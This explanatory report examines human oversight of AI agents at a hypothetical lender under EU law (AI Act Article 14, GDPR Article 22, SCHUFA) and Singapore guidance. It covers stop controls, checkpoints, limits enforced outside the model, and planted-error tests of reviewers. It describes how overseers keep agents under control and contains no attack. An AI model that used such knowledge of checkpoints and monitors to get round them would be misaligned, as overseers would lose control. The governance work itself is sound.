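If an overseer presses stop after step 2, the software can close the empty account, and no harm is done. If the overseer presses it after step 3, the customer has the money but the lender's records still show the loan as not paid out, so the agent may send another €5,000 when somebody restarts it. Stopping at this point is therefore unsafe, and it would be better to finish step 4 first.

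A database transaction cannot solve this alone, because cancelling it does not bring back money already sent to another bank. For each step, the lender needs a rule for whether to undo or complete it after a stop. Software outside the model should carry out these rules, since the overseer may have pressed stop because the model was behaving strangely.

Each payment should also have a unique number, so that the payment system rejects a second request with the same number. The customer then gets the money only once, even if the agent restarts with the wrong information.

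An agent may be working on 200 applications, each at a different step, when the overseer stops it. The overseer therefore needs a list of unfinished cases and somebody to deal with them. Stopping the agent may be safe for the lender but not for its customers. For example, an applicant who has been told that a loan is approved may be relying on the money to pay a deposit the next day.

### Whether the broad wording is enough

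The best defence of Article 14 is that its broad wording lets oversight increase with autonomy, without Parliament and the member states having to rewrite the law each time agents gain a new ability. If the loan agent only makes suggestions, a clear screen and a trained officer may be enough. If it issues decisions by itself, "commensurate" measures would have to include more, such as software limits, alerts about unusual patterns and regular checks of decisions that nobody reviewed.

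More detailed rules in the Act could easily have been worse. A law written for systems that produced one recommendation at a time might have required a person to approve each recommendation, which would be unworkable for an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour. Standards and guidelines can change faster than a law, and they can set different requirements for a loan agent and an insulin pump.

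But the broad wording gives companies little help until those standards and guidelines exist. One lender may have officers spend ten minutes on each refusal, while another has a single employee watch a dashboard that summarises 5,000 decisions a day. Both can declare their oversight commensurate because they assess themselves. The delay to December 2027 is useful only if CEN, CENELEC and the Commission use it to explain how companies can check whether their oversight works, ideally by testing how many errors their overseers catch.

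The flexibility also applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. Greater autonomy increases the oversight that a high-risk system needs, but it does not make a system high-risk. For example, a tool that only suggests a credit score to a lending officer is covered, but the lender's database agent is not, no matter how autonomous it is.

The European Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year, but under Article 7 it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, which do not include general office work. Extending Article 14 to all agents that can take high-impact actions would therefore require a new law.

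## Decisions about customers under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data and covers some of the agents that the AI Act leaves out. Article 22 restricts important decisions that a machine makes about people by itself. It applies whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act, and it can cover systems that use no AI, such as a spreadsheet formula that refuses loans.

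### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Under the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition in principle. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no customer objects.

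A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or obligations, for example by ending their contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. In their joint *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection authorities look at how much the decision affects a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

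The table shows how the two laws would probably treat some decisions that the lender's agents might make without a person.

| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a person a loan | Yes | Yes |
| Freezing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud | Probably not | Probably, if the customer loses access to their money for long |
| Closing a customer's dormant account | No | Probably, because it ends a contract |
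| Correcting a customer's postal address | No | No |
| Refusing a loan to a limited company | No | No, because the article protects people |

A company has to check the AI Act and EU data protection law separately. The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, but data protection law may still cover a decision by such a system to freeze an account, because a customer who cannot reach their money may be unable to pay the rent.

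### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may let a machine decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

The authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so an automated decision does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work as well. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. A lender with 40 loan applications a day would find it harder to argue that its loan officers could not handle them.

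Consent is difficult for a different reason, which is that it must be freely given. Applicants' consent would hardly be free if the lender turned away everyone who declined an automated decision. The lender would have to offer those people a decision by a loan officer instead, without putting them at a disadvantage.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must give people at least the right to have a person at the company intervene, to give their point of view, and to contest the decision. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must set out the safeguards. These may include human intervention, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The limits on using sensitive data, such as health information, are tighter.

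Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum fine for failures of human oversight.

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 can still apply when an employee clicks "approve" on a decision. Under the authorities' guidelines, a decision is "solely" automated if staff routinely apply what the software produces without any real influence on the result. To take a decision outside that category, the employee must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

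At the lender, an employee who may only pass refusals on to customers has no authority to change them. A new recruit who cannot read a payslip lacks competence. An experienced loan officer who sees only a score of 640 has not considered the relevant data. Neither has one who has every document on the screen but only 32 seconds for each application.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this question on 4 April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist team had looked at each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained how qualified they were.

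In another ruling on the same day, the court found that Uber's automated matching of drivers with passengers and its automated pricing also affected drivers significantly. A decision about one ride matters little, but a driver's income depends on many such decisions. A lender's AI agent could similarly affect a customer through many small decisions, such as repeatedly refusing extra days to pay.

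The rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but they show what evidence a court may want. A written policy that a loan officer reviews every refusal would probably not be enough. The lender would need records of who reviewed each case, what training they had, which documents they opened and how often they changed the outcome.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit information agency. It calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and sells them to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase data OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

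OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. The authority sided with SCHUFA, and OQ then went to court. The court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision, because any harm came from the independent decision of the company that used the score.

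Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions the court examined: there must be a decision, a machine must make it alone, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The difficult question was whether a score that SCHUFA sends to a bank is a "decision". Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly, so that it can include the result of a calculation. To assess the score's effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. It concluded that the score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

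The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its automated score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal, because SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. The CJEU left it to the German court to examine whether national law provided such an exception, but expressed serious doubts about the relevant German provision.

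### A recommendation that staff nearly always accept

Suppose the lender's loan agent only recommends, and loan officers make the final decision on each of 1,000 applications. The agent recommends approving 700 and refusing 300. The officers reverse 40 of the approvals and two of the refusals.

The officers have followed the agent's recommendation in 958 cases, or about 96%. They have accepted 298 of its 300 recommended refusals, or more than 99%. The figure for refusals is closer to what mattered in SCHUFA, where a low score almost always led to a refusal. If the officers accept these refusals without really examining them, the agent is deciding who does not get a loan, and Article 22 should apply even though an officer's name is on the letter.

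The analogy may not hold, though. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the court reasoned in part that neither would otherwise have to give the applicant a proper explanation. A lender that runs its own agent is responsible for both the recommendation and the refusal, so the applicant at least knows whom to ask. A court might therefore examine the loan officer's work, as in the Uber case, instead of treating the recommendation as the decision. The analogy is stronger if the lender buys recommendations from a company that scores applicants for many lenders.

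The CJEU also did not say how often a company must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. A high acceptance rate is not conclusive, since a careful officer may also agree with a good agent 99 times in 100. A court could reasonably find that this officer makes the decisions, but the lender would have to prove it, and the acceptance rate would make a judge suspicious.

The lender could gather evidence by having officers assess a random sample of applications before they see the agent's recommendation. If they reach the same conclusions as the agent, their agreement with it on other cases is more credible. This evidence is indirect, because officers may read less carefully when they can already see the agent's answer.

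### Explaining the decision

Anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's credit too weak.

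The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

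A useful explanation from the lender might be, "We used a monthly income of €1,900. With €2,300, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can then see that the agent misread a payslip showing €2,900.

Such a statement has to be true, which is harder to ensure with an agent than with a fixed formula, because a model's stated reason may not be the real one. The lender could test the explanation by rerunning the application with only the income changed. It should do this repeatedly, because the agent may answer differently each time. If the agent approves the loan in 11 of 20 runs at an income of €2,300, income is only part of the explanation, and the lender should also consider whether such an inconsistent agent should decide loans.

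### The new right for borrowers

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, gives borrowers a right that applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

Under Article 18, the right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The applicant can get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and that they can have a person assess the case.

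This makes the argument about SCHUFA less important for consumer loans. An applicant can demand a review because the agent took part, even if a loan officer carefully considered every document. The uncertainty remains for decisions outside the directive, such as closing an account. The directive takes effect through national laws, so a lender with customers in several countries has to check the rules in each.

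Neither law entitles the applicant to the loan. But a review in which an employee only reruns the agent and sends the same answer would hardly be human intervention. The reviewer should be able to change the result and consider whatever the applicant has added. Ideally, the reviewer would not be the officer who approved the refusal, since people can be reluctant to admit their own mistakes.

### Review before a decision and review on request

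A company can have a person review a decision before it takes effect or afterwards, when the customer asks. If the review before it takes effect is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the company relies on a contract or consent to automate the decision, a machine may issue it first, and a person has to review it only if the customer asks.

The difference matters because many people never ask for a review. Suppose the loan agent refuses 1,000 people in a month and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 100 people ask for a review, including ten who were wrongly refused, the reviewers never see the other 40 mistakes. Even if they correct nine of the ten, 41 mistakes remain. Officers who checked all 1,000 refusals beforehand would correct 25 mistakes if they noticed only half of them.

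Checking every case beforehand also takes far more work. With 40 hours in total, staff could spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 cases or 24 minutes on each of the 100 requests. The applicant can also supply facts that no earlier reviewer had, such as a period of parental leave that is about to end.

A review can come too late to undo the harm a decision causes. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to tell a customer what it has done about a request for one, and does not automatically suspend the decision in the meantime.

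A lender should therefore offer both, with earlier checks where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Requests for review can also reveal faults in the agent. If reviewers overturn five refusals because of parental leave, the lender should look for similar cases among applicants who did not request a review.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal is separate from the Omnibus on AI, which is already law. The proposed change would rewrite the right in Article 22 as a list of the cases in which companies may use automated decisions. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

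The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have favoured a smaller change. In March 2026, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal of the new structure from an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It moves the clarification about contracts to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Under that clarification, a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it.

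The fourth draft left both provisions unchanged, according to a June note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Two summaries of that position do not mention Article 22: The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

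The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before the two sides can negotiate. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposed GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. For now, companies have to follow the original Article 22.

Supporters of the change argue that a strict reading makes the contract exception almost useless. Given enough time, a person could decide nearly any loan application, so a company could hardly ever show that it needed a machine. Applicants may also prefer an answer in seconds, and they would keep the right to have a person intervene. Some supporters doubt that new wording would be enough. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the authorities that have read the GDPR broadly would read its new exemptions narrowly.

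Critics worry that companies could create the necessity themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. For example, a lender could dismiss its loan officers, promise every applicant an answer within ten seconds, and then say that only a machine can decide that quickly.

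Weaker GDPR rules could also make other laws less effective. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) cites the EU's Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps a right to human review. Workers would keep that right, but they could have less information and evidence when they use it.

The supporters are right that "could a person have done this?" is a poor test, since the answer is nearly always yes. But the critics' objection is serious, and the Council's version addresses it better than the Commission's. It keeps the prohibition as the starting point, and a court could still ask whether the contract requires an answer in ten seconds or the lender just saves money by giving one that fast.

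Under either version, more lenders would probably let their agents issue refusals, and loan officers would review a refusal only if the applicant asked. Applicants who did not know they could ask, or who assumed the machine was right, would get no human review.

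## Oversight worked out for one company with three agents

A lender that wants people to check its agents must decide how many reviewers to employ and what they should read. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples is a bank with customers in Singapore and Germany. Each working day, its agents send 2,000 emails, make 5,000 database changes and decide 300 loan applications. The loan agent would approve 180 applications and refuse 120, and a third of each group comes from Germany. All the volumes, times, limits and error rates in this example are assumptions, and a real lender would have to use its own.

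### Approving everything or only some actions

| Agent | Approving everything | Approving selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 2,000 emails × 1 minute = 33.3 hours | 100 emails × 2 minutes = 3.3 hours |
| Database | 5,000 changes × 30 seconds = 41.7 hours | 20 bulk changes × 10 minutes = 3.3 hours |
| Loan | 300 decisions × 10 minutes = 50 hours | 120 refusals × 15 minutes = 30 hours |
| Total per day | 125 hours | about 37 hours |
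| Reviewers needed | 21 | 7 |

Each reviewer reads cases for six hours a day, which leaves time for breaks, training and questions to colleagues.

If people had to approve everything, most of the 21 reviewers would spend the day on changes of address and emails about opening hours. The seven reviewers have fewer cases and more time for each. They read emails that make commitments (such as a refund or a decision on extra time to pay), database commands that change more than 50 records, and all loan refusals. An offer of less than the applicant asked for counts as a refusal, because otherwise an offer of €100 to somebody who needs €5,000 would go out as an approval.

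The seven people cannot simply stand in for one another. One checks emails, one checks database changes, and five are loan officers. The first two have more than two and a half hours to spare each day, but they may not know how to assess a loan. The loan officers have no spare time, because 120 refusals at 15 minutes each take 30 hours, which is a full six-hour day for each of the five.

This makes the plan sensitive to small changes in the loan agent's work. If the agent also decided applications at weekends, there would be 840 refusals a week instead of 600, and the lender would need seven loan officers. On a busy weekday, the software should let refusals wait rather than give an officer more than 24, because officers with more would probably keep up by reading less.

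### What each agent may do

The table gives one possible set of limits. They rely on the controls for databases and email described earlier, which work outside the model.

| | Email agent | Database agent | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks | Mail to any address except the one on the customer's file; deleting mail | Permanent deletion; changes to backups or permissions | Loans above the lender's maximum; changes to lending limits |
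| Waits for a reviewer | Any email that is not a pre-approved text | Any command that changes more than 50 records | Any refusal |
| Takes effect after a delay | Pre-approved texts leave after 30 minutes | Closed accounts stay restorable for 30 days | Money for approved loans leaves the next working day |
| Needs only a log entry | Reading and sorting mail | Correcting one address | Opening an applicant's documents |
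| What the reviewer sees | The customer's message, the draft, and the rule and account entry behind any promise | The exact command, the number of records it would change, and a sample of them before and after | The applicant's documents beside the figures the agent took from them, then the agent's reasons |
| Who can stop the agent | The email reviewer or the duty manager | The database reviewer or the duty manager | Any loan officer or the duty manager |
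| If nobody answers | The draft stays unsent and goes to a second reviewer after four hours | The request expires and the data stay as they are | The application stays open and goes to the head of lending after one working day |

**Emails.** The lender should not rely on the email agent to recognise promises in its own messages, so the agent can choose from a list of staff-approved texts, and software checks that the finished email matches one of them. None of these texts contains a promise or a balance. A customer who asks for a balance gets a link to log in. Any other email waits for the reviewer, so the figure of 100 a day depends on how well the list covers customers' usual questions. If 300 emails a day fell outside it, the lender would need a second email reviewer.

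A company can also check what goes into an agent. According to IMDA, Stability Solutions, a company in the US and Singapore, has employees vet messages from outsiders before they reach an agent that answers questions about its products. This can stop hidden instructions, but it would not catch a mistake in the agent's answer to an honest question. Vetting the lender's 2,000 incoming emails a day, at a minute each, would also take its staff about 33 hours.

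**Database changes.** A limit of 50 records does not catch every harmful change. Merging two different customers who share a name affects only two records, so software should refuse any merge unless the dates of birth and identity numbers match. It should also keep both original records after a merge.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a batch of 40 dormant-account closures has 15 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that the agent has applied the right rule, but it is hardly enough for a person to decide whether to end somebody's contract, and EU data protection law may require a human decision. An employee should therefore review the German accounts one by one. At ten accounts a day and five minutes each, this takes 50 minutes a day, which the database reviewer can spare.

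**Loans.** If software denies unanswered requests by default, as IMDA recommends, an agent's proposed refusal does not take effect until someone reviews it, and the application stays open. This protects the applicant from an unchecked refusal, but it doesn't help someone who needs the money by Friday if the application is still open on Monday. The head of lending therefore has to get the case early enough to decide it in time.

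One person should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it should require two people. Each agent also needs an owner. IMDA reports that at PwC Singapore, the owner of a report-writing agent is accountable for its use and for making sure people oversee it, while a separate risk team advises on controls. At the lender, the head of lending could own the loan agent but should not be able to raise its limits alone.

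The lender also has to limit what each agent can do outside its own system. By default, the drug company MSD lets agents in software it buys work only within that software, because suppliers may not have tested how an agent works across several systems. Similarly, the lender can let the email agent pass a customer's letter to the loan system but not change the income recorded there.

### Whether 180 approvals can stay automatic

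The plan lets the loan agent approve 180 applications a day on its own. These approvals can also do harm. If the agent reads an income of €1,900 as €2,900, the applicant may get a loan they cannot repay. A loan officer therefore checks ten random approvals a day before the company pays out the loans.

IMDA's framework can be read to allow this arrangement. Paying out a loan is irreversible and creates obligations, so it meets two of the triggers for human approval. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and the lender offers only small loans. The ministry's stricter statement to Parliament in May would require a person to review each loan. Since the framework is voluntary, the lender would not break any law by following the looser reading.

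The published accounts of MAS's Guidelines do not mention a duty for a person to approve every loan. The lender could probably defend automatic approval with a low maximum, regular testing and the daily sample. These loans would fall under "observe", one of SAFR's four outcomes.

The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan either. But the lender's oversight must be effective, and ten approvals a day are too few to reveal most patterns. Suppose the agent approves men at once but proposes to refuse equally creditworthy women, and the officers overturn those refusals. Both groups get loans, but the women wait a day longer. Nobody would notice this by reading approvals, so software has to compare how the agent treats different groups.

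Article 26 also requires a company that controls the data going into a high-risk system to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's text. A loan agent that works well with Singaporean payslips may misread German ones, which list different taxes and deductions. The lender should measure the agent's errors separately for each country before letting any German approval go out automatically.

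EU data protection law is the hardest for the lender to satisfy. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions with legal effects and does not say that the effects must be bad for the person. An approval has legal effects because it leads to a contract. Few successful applicants would complain, but after the SCHUFA judgment the lender cannot rely on that, so it needs one of the article's exceptions for its 60 German approvals a day.

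The lender would struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract, because nine loan officers could decide all 300 applications. Explicit consent is more promising. The lender could let German applicants choose between an immediate automated answer and a loan officer's answer the next day, on the same terms. If one in ten chose the officer, the officers would have six more approvals to consider each day, which would take an hour at ten minutes each. If a court or authority found the consent invalid, they would have to consider all 60 approvals, which would take ten hours a day.

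Automatic approval therefore seems compatible with both Singaporean documents and, if well monitored, with the AI Act. Its legality under data protection law depends on whether German applicants have a real choice.

### Planted-error tests

The plan depends on reviewers noticing mistakes. The lender can check whether they do with planted-error tests. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

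For the loan officers, someone outside their team takes an old application that the lender rightly approved and removes the applicant's name. They leave the payslip as it is, but change the income in the agent's record from €2,900 to €1,900 and make the agent appear to recommend a refusal. The case looks like any other in the queue. After the officer decides, software recognises the case number and discards the decision before it can affect a customer or the lender's accounts. The officer then learns the result.

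The planted mistakes should vary and resemble those the agent makes. One case might contain a different applicant's bank statement, and another might leave out a document the agent failed to open. If all the planted mistakes were wrong incomes, the officers would soon learn to check the income and little else.

Suppose each officer gets one planted error a day, and after 20 working days one of them has caught 14 of the 20, or 70%. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on the result. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from roughly 48% to 86%, so the officer may miss half of all mistakes or only one in seven. A colleague who caught 17 is not necessarily better, and the lender should not promote or discipline either of them because of these figures.

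More cases narrow the range:

| Results | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, one month: 14 of 20 | 70% | roughly 48% to 86% |
| Five officers, one month: 70 of 100 | 70% | roughly 60% to 78% |
| One officer, ten months: 140 of 200 | 70% | roughly 63% to 76% |

Pooling the five officers' results gives a useful answer within a month, but it can hide one officer's poor results. Four officers who catch 80% and one who catches 30% also average 70%. The lender can use the pooled rate to judge the checkpoint, and collect several months of results before judging an individual officer.

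The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real mistakes got through. Suppose that, of the 2,400 proposed refusals they see in a month, the officers overturn 84 that a second officer agrees were wrong. If they catch 70% of mistakes, there were about 84 ÷ 0.7 = 120 mistakes, so about 36 people were wrongly refused. If the catch rate is between 60% and 78%, the number is between 24 and 56. This estimate only works if the planted mistakes are as hard to notice as the real ones. If the planted ones are easier to notice, the officers have missed more real mistakes than the estimate suggests.

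An officer could catch all 20 planted errors by overturning every refusal, so the lender should also plant refusals it knows are correct and count how many of those the officer overturns.

Planting too many errors would make the test misleading, because people look harder when they find mistakes often. One planted case among 24 real ones is already a lot if only about one real refusal in 20 is wrong. The officers may do better while the tests are running, which is a good reason to run them permanently. The officers should know that the tests exist, but not which cases are planted. In Germany, the lender would also have to involve the works council, if there is one, because works councils have a say over software that monitors employees' performance.

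The lender should decide beforehand what it will do about a bad result. If the pooled rate fell below 60%, for example, it could have two officers read each refusal. Two officers who each catch 60% of mistakes would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, but both will probably miss the difficult ones. The second reading would also take another 30 hours a day. If it did not help, the lender should stop using the agent to propose refusals until it finds something that does.

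IMDA's framework suggests testing whether an agent passes cases to a person when the company's policy requires it. The lender can have the email agent draft 50 messages that contain a promise and check that all 50 stop at the checkpoint, since a reviewer can only correct emails that reach them.

The tests take 75 minutes of the loan officers' time each day, and the ten random approvals take another 100. The German applicants who choose an officer add 60 minutes. If two refused applicants a day ask for a new review, at half an hour each, that adds another 60. The total is about five hours a day, so the lender needs a sixth loan officer, making eight reviewers in all, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

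### How Singapore and the EU compare

Singapore's documents say more about how to check reviewers, while EU law gives customers more rights. For Singapore, the table covers IMDA's framework and MAS's Guidelines. The MAS entry on reviewers' competence comes from the 2025 draft, as summarised in Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*.

| | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | IMDA: voluntary. MAS: not binding law, but MAS can require a bank to fix shortcomings; takes effect in October 2027 and October 2028 | Both the AI Act and the GDPR are binding, with fines. The GDPR applies now, and the AI Act's rules for loan agents apply from 2 December 2027 |
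| Trigger | IMDA: high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and limits that users set. MAS: the bank's own risk rating | AI Act: the system's intended purpose. GDPR: an important decision that a machine makes alone |
| Timing of review | IMDA: before the action at checkpoints, with automated monitoring alongside. MAS: the bank decides in proportion to the risk | AI Act: while the system is in use, but not necessarily before each decision. GDPR: before the decision, or on request if the company relies on a contract or consent |
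| Reviewer's competence | IMDA: knowledge of the work and of the agent's common failures. MAS: the necessary capabilities and authority | AI Act: competence, training, authority and support. GDPR: authority and competence to change the decision |
| Stop control | IMDA: a way to take a faulty agent offline. MAS: consider suspending a supplier's AI if its risk is too high | AI Act: a control that halts the system in a safe state. GDPR: none |
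| Checks on reviewers | IMDA: regular audits, for example of override rates and response times. MAS: regular review of controls, including human oversight | AI Act: overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. GDPR: the company may have to prove that a person had real influence. Neither sets a test |
| Affected person's rights | Neither document gives a right to human review | Notice that a high-risk system is involved, an explanation, and human review of automated decisions; for most consumer loans, review even if a person took part |

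**For the email agent**, Singapore expects more oversight than the EU. The lender's delay and checkpoint fit IMDA's framework reasonably well, though not the ministry's stricter statement. MAS would probably want more than basic policies, because the agent sends emails as well as drafting them. The EU's AI Act requires no human oversight of this agent unless it starts to judge who can afford a loan. Customers must still know they are dealing with AI, and the GDPR could apply if an email refused something important, such as extra time to pay.

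**The database agent** falls under IMDA's advice when it is about to delete data permanently or do something unusual. MAS would expect controls that match the harm the agent could do. The AI Act does not require anyone to oversee the agent, but the GDPR requires the lender to protect personal data against accidental loss and may also require a human decision before the lender closes a German customer's account.

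The lender should write down why it considers these two agents outside the high-risk category. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, warns that many companies have opinions about this but no approved document. A short note for each agent would be enough to start with, if somebody rereads it whenever the agent gets a new task.

**The loan agent** needs the most oversight in both places. In Germany, the lender has all of a deployer's duties under the AI Act and must review decisions on request. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the required assessment of the effects on people's rights must cover how often the lender will use the system and what the lender will do if a risk materialises, and the lender must keep the assessment up to date. The lender would therefore have to update it to include a planned change from reviewing all refusals to reviewing half of them.

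IAPP also says companies tend to show an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is supposed to oversee the agent, but not whether they can. The officers' daily workload and the results of the planted-error tests would be much better evidence.

In Singapore, MAS is increasingly likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections, according to Hogan Lovells. An industry handbook published with MAS in March 2026 gives banks advice on applying the Guidelines, including to agents.

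Refused applicants in Singapore cannot insist on a review, so the lender could review only its 40 German refusals and let the other 80 go out automatically. This would save 20 hours a day, the work of more than three loan officers. But MAS might object, and the policy would be hard to justify in any case, because the agent is no more accurate for applicants in Singapore than for those in Germany, and a misread payslip harms them just as much.

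### Whether review cancels out the savings

Companies use agents to save staff time, so one objection to oversight is that paying people to check the agents defeats the purpose. The best available figure is from the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and use of the AI model made up 20% to 25%.

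The figure comes from one agent, and Pan works for a company that sells technology for building such systems. It also shows how the costs divide, but not whether the agent saves money. If a case costs €5 without the agent and €1 with it, including €0.72 for oversight, the bank saves €4.

The lender can make the same comparison. Suppose its staff, without agents, would need five minutes for each email, two minutes for each database change and 45 minutes for each loan. The work would take about 558 hours a day, which would require roughly 93 employees working six hours each. Approving everything the agents do takes 125 hours a day, so the lender would still save more than three quarters of the staff time. Review cancels out the savings only when checking a case takes about as long as doing the work, which may be true for a complicated loan but not for a change of address.

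The objection is stronger against needless review. If the lender's costs were split as in McKinsey's example, cutting review from 125 hours to 37 would roughly halve its running costs. The reply is therefore to limit review to cases where it is likely to change the outcome. Pan also recommends this, and says that rejected loans, suspected fraud and large transfers to new recipients may need a person. Human review may be unnecessary for an agent that only collects documents within tight limits.

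By rough estimate, reviewing refusals corrects more errors per hour than reviewing pre-approved texts would. If 5% of the 120 refusals are wrong and the officers catch 70% of those, they correct about four a day, or one for about every seven hours of work. If the email reviewer also read the 1,900 pre-approved texts, and one in 1,000 were wrong, the same catch rate would mean one correction for about every 24 hours of work, and most would fix something like wrong opening hours.

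Seven hours of a loan officer's pay may still be more than the lender earns from a small loan, so a lender that considered only its own profit might stop reviewing refusals even though the review works. The decision should not rest entirely on the lender's cost calculations, because the applicant's loss matters too.

Pan notes that a checkpoint can be worth keeping for accountability even if people rarely intervene. Before the lender cuts back a checkpoint, it should look at the catch rate as well as the number of corrections. Suppose the email reviewer sees 6,000 drafts in three months and corrects 12. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, the drafts contained about 15 mistakes, and the lender could add some common replies to its list of pre-approved texts. If the catch rate is 10%, the drafts contained about 120 mistakes and customers received about 108 of them, so the lender should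 improve the review before it considers reducing it.
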